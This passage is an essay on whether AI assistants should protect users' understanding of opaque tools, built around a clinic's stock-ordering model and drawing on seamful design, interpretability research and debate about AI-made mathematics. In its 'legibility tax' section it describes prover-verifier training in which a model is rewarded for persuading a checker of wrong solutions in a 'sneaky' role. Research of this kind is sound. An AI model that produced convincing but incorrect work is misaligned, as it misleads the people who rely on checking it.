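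No manager in this example has made a mistake or has reason to regret her decision, so asking each one to reflect would not help. The benefit of a manager's understanding goes mostly to other clinics. An AI system could check the sheet instead, but if the same model wrote the sheet, it might miss the same fault.

### The reply from paternalism

On this view, adults are entitled to decide whether to understand their tools, even if they decide badly. It is the obvious objection to protecting understanding whatever users say they want, which these problems may tempt an assistant's developer to do. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill discusses a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, since only he can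 judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The clinic's learned model is at most risky, and the assistant has plenty of time to give a warning, so by Mill's reasoning it should warn the clinic and then let it decide.

Adaptive preferences do not defeat this argument. Even if the manager's wishes are unreliable because convenience has shaped them, the assistant's idea of what she would truly want is hardly more reliable, since the assistant has never run a clinic and its developer has shaped its views. A company that sells assistants might also conclude, out of self-interest, that its customers would endorse relying on it more. OpenAI's distinction between predicting a decision and treating it as already made gives some protection against both mistakes.

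The objection is stronger when an assistant has many users. A doctor who thinks he knows best affects a few thousand patients, who can look for another doctor. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could impose one preference for readable tools on all of them, including people like the market trader who would lose money by it. The passage Mowshowitz quotes also rejects a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". An assistant would be making that kind of decision if it quietly steered managers towards reading the shared sheet to keep up the number of people checking it.

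But somebody could openly arrange the same protection. At 50 pounds a month each, sixty managers would cost 3,000 pounds a month, or three pounds for each of the thousand clinics. A professional association could collect the money, pay the sixty to keep reading the sheet, and circulate what they found. The other managers could then ignore how the sheet works without guilt. When individually sensible choices produce a result nobody wants, this kind of arrangement seems a better remedy than an assistant that overrides those choices. An organisation would have to notice the problem, and the assistant could help by pointing it out.

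The objection is less useful when the user has expressed no view, because the assistant has to show some tool first and many people will keep whatever they are given. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued that, since some default is unavoidable, the people who set it may as well choose a helpful one, provided that others can easily opt out. Sturgeon and colleagues observe that such nudges can themselves look like a limit on agency. Geerts's reply on Borgmann's behalf applies here too, since an assistant that always presents the best-performing tool is also steering people. Respect for the user's authority rules out concealing the model or refusing to build it, but it doesn't determine which tool the assistant should show first. A manager who doesn't know there is a choice may keep whichever tool that is.

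### Whose decision it is at the clinic

"The user" is easy to identify when a man asks for help with his own garden. It is harder at the clinic, where the manager makes the request, the receptionist types in the stock count, nurses use the gloves, the owner pays for them, and patients lose their appointments when the gloves run out. These people could still disagree after careful reflection.

The manager and the owner have different interests. The manager has to find the time to keep up with the sheet, while the owner gets the savings from the model. If she expects to change jobs in a year, she will probably leave before the first serious failure. She might sincerely endorse not understanding the tool, and her successor would have to deal with the consequences. Or she might enjoy the sheet and keep it at the owner's expense. Her reflective endorsement settles whether reliance is good for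 her, but it doesn't settle how the assistant should spend the clinic's money.

The receptionist and the nurses mostly need to know how to use the tool and to have somebody to ask. A nurse who finds twelve boxes of dressings where she expected forty wants the manager to be able to tell her whether it is a mistake. That is a reason for at least one person at the clinic to understand the orders, even if each member of staff would prefer that someone else did.

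Patients give the assistant no instructions, but they are third parties, whose interests Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should still consider. Patients would presumably care whether the supplies were there, not how the clinic ordered them, much as the citizens' juries put accuracy first in healthcare. A stock reserve with an alarm would satisfy them just as well as a manager who knew the six rules. They would have more reason to want an explanation if the same assistant built a tool that decided who got the next appointment, because a patient kept at the bottom of the list would want to know why.

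The company that supplies the assistant may limit the user's choices in advance. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's rules let developers direct an application within the company's boundaries, and let users direct the model's work within the developer's limits. If the clinic gets its assistant through a firm that sells ordering models, the firm may have set up the assistant to offer only those models, leaving the manager to choose among options that suit the firm.

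With none of those restrictions, the assistant could handle the request in a few sentences. It could tell the manager that the model should save about 300 pounds a month, but that nobody at the clinic will be able to understand why it orders what it does. It could add that she could keep the sheet as a backup and use it for one order in four. It could then ask which she prefers and whether the owner should have a say, since the owner would bear most of the loss if the choice goes wrong. If she chooses the model alone, the assistant should build it as well as it can. It could also save a short note of what she chose and why, so that the next manager can reconsider the decision.

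## The view that tools should show their workings where it matters

Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, think a tool can be easy to use by default and still show users the parts of its workings they might need. This may give the clinic's manager an option between a sheet she can follow and a model she can't. The learned model could place routine orders without notifying her but warn her when the supplier changes its delivery schedule. She would keep most of the savings and know when to check an order, although she still couldn't work out how the model had calculated it.

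### From invisible tools to beautiful seams

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, inspired much of the design that hides how technology works. In 1994 he wrote that "a good tool is an invisible tool" (quoted in Chalmers and MacColl, 2003, *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*). He meant that people should be able to concentrate on the task without noticing the tool. A driver, for example, doesn't think about the twenty or thirty electric motors in a car.

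Companies and research funders turned this ideal into a demand for seamless systems, in which users can't tell where one part ends and the next begins. Weiser himself thought seamlessness was a misleading goal because it amounted to making everything the same, and he called for systems with "beautiful seams". One of his examples was joining a paint program to a text editor. If they were joined well, someone could paint a few letters with a brush, use the editor to search for and replace some of them, and then wash colour over the result. Each program would keep its strengths, and the user would know which one was doing what.

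The sociologist Sherry Turkle described a related change in the meaning of "transparent" in *Life on the Screen* (1995). Early users of personal computers called a machine transparent if they could get at its workings. After Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, with its icons and desktop, people increasingly used the word for a computer they could operate without knowing how it worked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word in the older sense when it describes the ideal AI agent as a "transparent collaborator", whose actions are always visible and whose reasoning is always accessible. Many designers still use "transparent" to mean that users don't notice the technology. A supplier who promises the clinic a transparent ordering model could therefore mean that staff can see how it works, or that they can use it without knowing.

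Chalmers and MacColl argued that seams are often unavoidable and sometimes useful. A mobile phone shows its signal strength, so a caller with one bar can walk to a window. It hides the handover from one mast to another, because few callers want to know about it. Users also find their own uses for seams, such as blaming a weak signal to get out of a conversation.

Chalmers and MacColl gave a museum guide built by the Glasgow group as an example of hiding too much. Visitors carried handheld computers around an exhibition, and people taking part online could see their positions on a map. The sensors were accurate to about half a metre half the time, but one reading in twenty was wrong by more than 1.8 metres. The map still showed each visitor as an exact point. This point sometimes jumped by up to two metres, which made it harder to tell what the visitor was looking at. Chalmers and MacColl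 thought a blurred area might have worked better. They listed four ways to present uncertain information: show only what is certain, show everything as if it were certain, show the uncertainty openly, or make use of it.

Chalmers and his Glasgow colleague Areti Galani then questioned Weiser's ideal more directly. *Seamful interweaving* (2004) argues that a focus on tools that disappear is too narrow, because using a tool without thinking depends on sometimes stopping to think about it. People learn to use a tool smoothly partly by working out why it went wrong, adapting it, or teaching somebody else. All of this is harder if they can never examine the tool.

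### A game in the gaps of a wireless network

The Glasgow group tested seamful design in an outdoor game called Bill, which they later developed into Treasure. Players carried handheld computers with GPS and wi-fi, which showed virtual coins on a map, many of them outside the range of the wireless network. Players picked up a coin by walking to it and pressing a button, but had to return to the network and upload it to score points. They could also steal coins from a nearby opponent, but only if both players were within range of the network, so carried coins were safe from theft in the coverage gaps.

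*Gaming on the Edge*, by Chalmers, Barkhuus and colleagues, reports 14 trial games with 46 players. In the first version, ten students played one against one and had to discover the network's coverage for themselves, which frustrated them. They attempted about six thefts each, but only one succeeded in the whole trial. The second version combined the players' signal readings into a shared map during the game, with green squares for strong coverage and yellow for weak. Successful thefts rose to an average of 1.6 per player per game. But the designers had also doubled the number of players in each game and put them in teams, so the map may explain only part of the increase.

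Players of Treasure improved with practice. In *Picking Pockets on the Lawn*, Barkhuus, Chalmers and colleagues observed nine pairs, four of which played three games. Players averaged 0.9 thefts each in their first game, 2.6 in their second and 5.3 in their third. Some realised that their opponents' screens didn't always match what was happening on the lawn, and hid behind trees to ambush them. One woman disliked her first game because she couldn't find the signal, but enjoyed her third game the most because she felt more in control.

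The players learned where the network failed and what they could do there with no knowledge of radio and hardly any working model of the network. The clinic's manager could perhaps also learn when to distrust her model without learning how it calculates. But the players had come to explore, and a mistake lost them only a few imaginary coins. Barkhuus and colleagues left open whether the approach would be useful outside games.

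### Finding the seams in an AI system

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to explainable AI (XAI), a field that mostly tries to explain how a model reaches its decisions. In the paper's example, a loan officer named Nadia uses software that rejects an application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the factors behind the decision, and none looks wrong to her. But its developers last updated it in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. Regulations in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review. Even a complete account of the model's calculation would not include the new limit, because the model doesn't contain it.

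Ehsan and colleagues define a seam in an AI system as a mismatch between what its designers assumed and what happens when people use it. They propose a way for design teams to find seams before the seams cause harm. The team imagines breakdowns, such as a loan officer accepting every recommendation, then asks how it would cause them on purpose. To prompt ideas, it goes through six stages of the system's life: collecting data, training, testing, entering data in everyday use, using the results, and updating the system. It writes down each seam as an expectation and the reality that might contradict it.

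Finally, the team decides which seams to reveal, choosing only those that would help users act on the AI's recommendation, give them grounds to reject it, or let them adapt it to a purpose of their own. The team puts these on a card that the user sees with the decision, and can hide the rest. Nadia might see a warning on her card that the model predates the 2021 rules.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the method with 43 people, including designers, data scientists, product managers, researchers and five loan officers. Each worked through Nadia's case in a video session of about an hour. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand, but all of them found at least one seam. They wrote 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 concerned the system's use and upkeep after launch. One loan officer noted that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict. Another participant applied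 the idea to airline prices during the pandemic. A travel agent who knew that the pricing model was trained on pre-pandemic data would have had reason to question its prices without rejecting them all.

The participants thought seams would help users understand why an AI system *can't* take something into account, which ordinary explanations often leave out. That seems right in Nadia's case. But nobody in the study used a lending system with the cards built in, so Ehsan and colleagues could not measure whether officers would catch more wrong rejections or how much time the cards would take. The participants had also seen sample seams before they started, and they gave favourable opinions to the researchers who had invented the method. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative and leave the effects on users to later research.

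### What designers should hide

Every system hides something, so a designer has to decide what to reveal, and when and how. Inman and Ribes made this point in *Beautiful Seams* (2019), where they treated seamless and seamful design as complementary. In *PatchLens* (2026), Lincroft, Chan and colleagues conclude from this that hiding a mechanism is as much a design decision as revealing it. They also draw on a test from Chalmers and Galani, who thought a system could reveal a seam when the user's task is to understand or change what lies beneath it, provided the display is robust, simple and easy to manipulate.

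By this test, it is right to hide information the user has no use for, such as the handover between phone masts. The user's needs can change from week to week. The clinic's manager has no use for the delivery schedule in an ordinary week, but she needs it as soon as the supplier changes it.

The designer Holly Robbins wanted to reveal technology for a different reason, to answer Borgmann's complaint about devices. In *Disrupting the Device Paradigm* (2015), Robbins criticises the Nest thermostat, which learns a household's routine and sets the temperature by itself. Robbins thinks the data displayed in its app makes heating even more abstract. Robbins prefers the example of Cuban drivers who have kept American cars from the 1940s and 1950s running by making their own parts. Trade sanctions forced Cubans to do this, though American hot-rod enthusiasts do similar work for pleasure. Robbins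 suggests letting people leave traces on their connected objects, so that a person and an object can change together over the years.

*Materializing Technologies* (2018), Robbins's doctoral thesis, widens the idea to traces that make a technology's materials and networks noticeable, and presents ten objects from this work. Robbins did not test whether the objects changed how anyone lived with technology. Robbins also limits how much technology should reveal, recommending that life-support machines stay automated and warning that a view of the circuits inside a case may only confuse people. A screen full of the learned model's numbers would be no more useful to the manager.

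### When an agent operates the interface

People can lose track of a system even when its mechanism is simple. *Towards Explainable User Interfaces* (Dix, Turchi and Wilson, 2025) argues that interfaces need to be explainable whether or not they contain AI. A slip of the finger on a small touchscreen can change the result completely, and a notification or an intelligent agent may alter the screen without being asked. Users then wonder "what just happened?" or "how can I do this again?" A record of recent actions would answer many such questions. If the manager finds the glove order set to zero, she first needs to know whether the receptionist, the assistant or the ordering model changed it.

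Designers of AI agents have begun to build displays of this kind. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects examples of systems that show users an agent's thoughts, plans and actions, including some that let users edit the plan before the agent carries it out. An editable plan shows the user what the agent intends to do while the user can still change the outcome. A long transcript of everything the agent considered might contain the same information, but the user would have to find it. *Affora* (2026) proposes interfaces that people and agents can share, with a common display of what is possible, what has happened and the system's current state. If the assistant changed an order overnight, the manager would see the change in the same place as her own edits.

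PatchLens goes further and shows users some of what happens in the language model's layers of calculation, which a chat window hides. It lists the words closest to the model's internal state at each layer, and lets users drag a state from one prompt into another to see what changes. In one demonstration, the model gives "Rome" to complete a sentence about the city where the Colosseum stands. When a user drags in a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris".

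Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with a popular teaching tool in an experiment with 61 non-experts. People using PatchLens reported less mental effort, and 21 of the 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. The easier display therefore got people to explore, but the results were inconclusive about which tool taught people more.

In an earlier workshop, a philosophy student looking for gender stereotypes gave a language model the pairs "king: queen" and "actor: actress" and asked it to complete "pilot". Several of the model's intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer produced a different answer. The student was not sure how to draw firm conclusions from this about the model's general behaviour. A manager who looked inside her ordering model could have the same trouble, because seeing how it arrived at one glove order would not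 show her when its orders usually go wrong.

### A seamful version of the clinic's model

A more useful display for the manager would start from the ways the clinic could run out of supplies. Following Ehsan and colleagues' method, the assistant could ask how it would make the clinic run out of gloves without anyone noticing. It might find the following seams.

| What the model expects | What could happen | What the manager sees |
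|---|---|---|
| Weekly deliveries | The supplier switches to every four weeks | A warning on each order until she confirms the new schedule |
| Product codes that match the supplier's list | The supplier changes its codes | The items that the supplier no longer recognises |
| Appointments that predict what the clinic will use | A vaccination campaign takes place outside the booking system | A monthly question about planned events |
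| A stock count every Monday | The receptionist misses a week | The date of the last count |
| A particular server to run on | The supplier moves the model to another server | Nothing, because she has no use for the information |

The tool could also show its uncertainty, as Chalmers and MacColl recommended for the museum map. It might order 40 boxes of gloves and add that the clinic will probably use between 30 and 50. If gloves were cheap that week, the manager could use that range to decide to order 50 instead.

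The six-rule sheet would be useful even if the clinic stopped ordering from it. The tool could run the sheet in the background and flag any item whose two orders differ widely, such as 400 boxes from the model and 60 from the sheet. The manager couldn't follow the model's calculation, but she could follow the sheet's and ask what might justify the difference. The comparison would fail if the same wrong product codes distorted both orders, so the tool also needs a separate warning about codes.

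With this design, the manager would know much more about the model's limits but understand only slightly better how it works, and she couldn't repair it herself. That may be enough for someone who wants protection against running out of gloves. It would not satisfy Simondon, who thought people should understand their machines.

### Burden, false confidence and control

Every warning takes up someone's time. One participant in Ehsan and colleagues' study worried about "seam bloat", in which designers display so many seams that users can't cope. The clinic's tool would have to balance catching mistakes against taking up people's time. Suppose one order a month contains a mistake worth catching. A sensitive setting flags 48 items a month and catches 90% of the mistakes, so about one flag in 53 is genuine. A stricter setting flags eight items and catches 60%, so about one in 13 is genuine.

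If each flag takes two minutes to check, the sensitive setting takes the manager an extra 80 minutes a month, worth about 33 pounds at the 25 pounds an hour assumed earlier. It catches three more mistakes every ten months, so it is worth using only if a missed mistake costs more than about 111 pounds. This assumes she checks the fifty-third flag as carefully as the first, but after fifty false alarms she may well approve the next one without looking. She also has to remember how the sheet works to understand the comparison, so the tool would not save all the time she now spends keeping up with the sheet.

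A display can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, distinguish such accidents from "dark patterns", designs that deliberately trick users. They re-examine a study in which people watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots took identical actions but described them differently. One gave reasons, another stated only what it was doing, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers that estimated how good each possible action was, without giving reasons. The researchers included the numbers as a baseline and did not expect them to increase trust.

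People trusted the numbers anyway. Participants with a background in AI associated mathematics with intelligence, and many expected to be able to act on the numbers later, even though they couldn't make sense of them. Participants without that background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The study recorded people's impressions of videos, which is weaker evidence than watching whom they follow when a robot is wrong, but it is still a reason for the clinic not to print "94% confidence" beside every order. A range of 30 to 50 boxes is safer because the manager can compare it with what the clinic later uses.

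Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that make people stop and think, such as ones that show how a result would change if the facts were different. The clinic's tool could show that with ten fewer appointments it would have ordered 36 boxes. They also recommend seamful explanations, though they report no test of whether these prevent the problem. These explanations can mislead too, since a manager who sees four warnings on the card may assume that nothing else can go wrong. The card would include the model's tendency to over-order after public holidays only if someone had already noticed it.

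Whoever chooses what to display also gains power. Participants in the lending study predicted that a product team eager to sell its software might clash with an ethics team that wanted to reveal a flaw. They suggested agreeing on goals before the work starts, which helps only if the product team is willing to agree. A firm selling the clinic its ordering model would be reluctant to disclose that the model was never trained on data from such a small clinic. The method also treats the loan officer as the user, so Nadia would see the warning about the outdated limit, but Ahmed, who has the most to gain from challenging the decision, might never hear of it.

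A team can also end up displaying a flaw because that is easier than repairing it. If the supplier's new product codes confuse the model, the supplier should update the model, and a warning is second best. Participants in the lending study noted that a team could remove many seams once it had found them and keep the card for those it could not fix.

Letting users choose to see more would partly solve the problem of control. According to Chalmers and MacColl, some phones could display which cell they were using, but only if the network operator allowed it. One of the two researchers had switched this option on. The assistant could likewise keep the card short but let the manager open the full list of known seams, including those it had decided to hide. If the supplier forbade this, the assistant could at least tell her so before she chose the model. Participants in the lending study also wanted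 users to be able to add seams to a shared collection. A manager who noticed the over-ordering after public holidays could then warn the other clinics, even if neither she nor the supplier knew the cause.

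## Whether opaque tools really work better

The clinic's manager needs a card of warnings only because the learned model orders better than the six-rule sheet. If somebody could write a readable sheet that also wasted just 5% of the budget, she would lose nothing by using it. How often opaque tools really work better than readable ones depends on the kind of data they work with and on what people count as working well.

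### Tables of data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people accept such gaps too readily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. She writes that with such data, short lists of rules and other simple models often predict about as well as neural networks if someone has prepared the columns carefully.

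Rudin's main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that the two tools have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on the Broward County records, while a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

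A long form also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

By Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, so matching its accuracy with an interpretable model shows little about what a truly complex model could do. Rudin also cites other work in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones. But an accuracy of 65% suggests that the records hold little information about who will be arrested again, which limits even a complex model. Other tables may contain more patterns for such a model to find.

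Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some of them about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance much more by reading the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

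share of cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

The number *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Even Rudin's method therefore gives up some accuracy to keep the list short. She claims that a good search usually finds a short list that loses very little accuracy.

At the clinic, this would mean trying to improve the sheet before accepting its 8% waste. Suppose the manager finds from the past year's orders that much of the waste comes from school holidays, when fewer patients book. A seventh rule that reduces orders before each holiday might bring waste down to 6%. The model would then save only 100 pounds a month. On the earlier assumptions about failures, the sheet would be worth using if serious failures happened more often than once in 107 months, instead of once in 46.

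Rudin admits that building good readable models takes effort and expertise, which many organisations lack. An AI assistant can supply some of both. For example, language models wrote stock-ordering rules for Huang, Yang and their colleagues. However, the reported gains were over other readable rules, so they don't show how close such rules come to the best opaque model.

Sven Kruschel and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025). They tested seven types of generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each column's effect and adds the results, against seven common machine-learning methods on twenty tables of data. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But opaque methods are improving too. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* (2025) that TabPFN, a neural network trained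 on millions of artificial tables, clearly beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The strongest earlier methods were also too complex to read, so the result doesn't measure TabPFN's advantage over a short list of rules, but it suggests that the gap between the two may be widening for small tables like the clinic's.

Comparisons like these usually assume that people understand the simple models. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, complained that researchers test most methods of explaining models on standard datasets, with no particular user in mind. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) tested people in two public-policy settings. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output or work out how to change it, and how well people thought they understood it. They found no direct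 trade-off between accuracy and explainability. This only partly supports Rudin, because people could understand some opaque models as well as the supposedly interpretable ones. More information about a model also sometimes confused them. If the manager misreads a list of rules, it gives her little more control than the learned model does.

### Images, language and wireless chips

Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision. To a computer, a photograph is millions of brightness values, none of which means much alone, so nobody can write useful rules about individual values. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, entrants had five guesses at what each photograph showed. A neural network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up, which relied on visual features designed by researchers, missed it 26.2% of the time. Similarly, nobody has written a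 readable set of rules that translates a hospital letter as well as a neural network can. Rudin thinks designers can still build in some interpretability, for instance by having a system base its answers on similar past cases.

In wireless chips, an opaque design beats what engineers had managed before. In December 2024, researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing the millimetre-wave chips found in 5G modems. According to the abstract of *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers typically choose a layout in advance and adjust its dimensions by trial, calculation and experience. They are trying to get the right scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal passes through and how much bounces back at each frequency. This approach becomes impractical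 when engineers have no suitable template, according to the abstract of *AI-Enabled Inverse Design of Harmonic Terminated mmWave PAs and Frequency Doublers*. Inverse design instead starts from the desired behaviour and uses a deep-learning system to find a shape that produces it.

The resulting shapes look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the Princeton work, says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that his team manufactured chips and found that they performed better than existing designs. The system also took hours to do work that would have taken people weeks. But many of its designs did not work at all, and Sengupta said human designers still had to correct its mistakes. Princeton University's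 *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) says he now leads a $10 million effort to automate more of the process.

The engineers gave up less comprehension than the strange shapes suggest, because people often couldn't fully understand the conventional chips either. Opacity also matters less for a chip than for an ordering model. Engineers can test a finished chip against its specification before they sell it, the physics won't change, and nobody repairs a faulty chip by redrawing its circuits in the field.

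### The legibility tax

Some AI systems show their working, and training can make that working harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

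The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the prover's latest attempts. By the end, the prover had become more accurate, and contractors could check its helpful solutions just as well as they could check solutions from before training. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the other model. The difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when training also requires solutions that people can check.

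Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because their model had to use the same text to work out the problem and to explain the solution. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without regard to readability and training another to rewrite the solution. When Kim and Lee tried this, the tax almost disappeared: their solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model they trained in much the same way as OpenAI's prover got only 22.3% right, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. However, Kim and Lee used small models that were already old and did not ask anyone to check the solutions, so they showed that rewriting preserves accuracy but not that it helps human readers.

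Rewriting works for mathematics because if every step of a solution is valid, it doesn't matter how the first model found the answer. But if a model orders 400 boxes of gloves and a second model writes a plausible reason for it, the manager has no proof that the order was right or that the reason had anything to do with the first model's calculation. Rudin objects to explanations of opaque models on these grounds. An explanation that matches a model's behaviour 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that matched it perfectly could replace the model.

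### What accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually test a model on records from the same source as its training data, which can make the model look better than it is. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of machine. The network might do much worse at a hospital with different equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't examine the model to find out why.

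A person using a tool may also be more or less accurate than the tool alone. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that separately without knowing how the other factors are weighted, and some may not realise they need to.

The comparison should also include repairs. Suppose that whenever the supplier changes its delivery schedule, a specialist charges the clinic 1,500 pounds to retrain the model, and the clinic wastes another 900 pounds while it waits. With the original sheet, the manager changes one number. The model's advantage is 4,200 pounds a year, counting the time she would spend keeping up with the sheet. One schedule change a year would reduce this to 1,800 pounds, and two would eliminate it. If an assistant could retrain the model in an afternoon, most of the repair cost would disappear.

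Readable tools don't always do better in practice. A rule can go out of date as easily as a model, and London's examples from medicine show that a plausible theory can do harm for decades. But people who say they would choose accuracy over an explanation are often thinking of a single test score, and the tool that scores higher may not serve them better over several years.

### When understanding is the product

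On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that three days earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and ideally put in textbooks. Companies that rush to announce results often leave no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work. The medallists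 fear that producing answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn writes that AI systems often produce solutions that may be correct but are cryptic and needlessly complicated, and somebody else has to do the unpleasant work of making sense of them. He also doubts that the rest of the world could just request answers from mathematicians, because people who lack understanding tend not to ask the questions that would help them most.

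Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He therefore sees computer-checked AI proofs as an addition to mathematicians' tools. He compares the change to the arrival of atomic clocks and GPS, which made it easy to find the time and one's position. This was once a major scientific challenge, and he says that nobody mourns the convenience. The elders of Igloolik also welcomed the convenience, but they mourned some of what was lost with it.

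In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen finds it disturbing that economists may one day get the right answer by pressing a button, without carrying the ideas in their heads. He still expects enormous benefits to economic science.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others have the opposite priorities. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong, but he agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood that topic much better when he later studied it.

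Nguyen's argument works for people who only need to know that a theorem is true. An engineer can safely use a computer-checked result that nobody understands. The argument is much weaker for a mathematician who wants to know *why* the theorem is true, or for an 11-year-old who would have learned from trying to prove it. For them, an opaque proof is worse than one they can follow, even if it comes sooner.

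### Where the dilemma is real

People have to choose between performance and comprehension mainly with tools that interpret images, sound or ordinary language, and with designs like the wireless chips, where good solutions lie outside the patterns engineers know. With tools that work from meaningful tables, as the clinic's does, a large performance gap is often a sign that nobody has tried hard enough to write a good readable version. The assistant should try to write one before asking the manager to choose. Some gaps will remain, and a three-point gap could be among them. With programs and proofs, the main downside of readability is usually the work of rewriting them, which an assistant can increasingly do itself.

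Even when opaque methods do work better, a tool may need them for only one part. Suppose the clinic puts a camera in its stockroom so the receptionist doesn't have to do the Monday count. Recognising half-hidden boxes of gloves in a photograph probably takes a neural network, and nobody at the clinic could follow how it does so. But the network only has to produce a count, say 60 boxes, and the six rules can turn that number into an order. If the number looks wrong, the manager can open the cupboard and count the boxes.

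## Whether understanding a tool helps people use and improve it

A readable tool that performs slightly worse may still be the better choice if understanding it lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Kieras and Bovair (1983) observed in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that knowing how a device works seems obviously valuable, yet almost anyone can dial an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network operates. Some makers of word processors had apparently decided to leave such knowledge out of their manuals. If they were right that users don't need it, and the same is true of tools that AI makes, comprehension would be worth protecting only for its own sake.

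### A control panel with something inside

Kieras and Bovair taught 40 people to make one light flash on a panel that had a switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. Half the participants were first told that the panel fired a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*, and were shown a diagram of its supposed insides. In the diagram, power flowed through a booster into two energy stores, and the knob could connect either store to the weapon. They had to pass a quiz on the diagram before they went on. Both groups then practised the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Some included unnecessary steps so that people could find shortcuts. Everyone took two tests that day, and most came back for a third a week later.

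| Measure | Studied the diagram | Learned only the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct attempts across the three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Shortcuts taken when one was possible, a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

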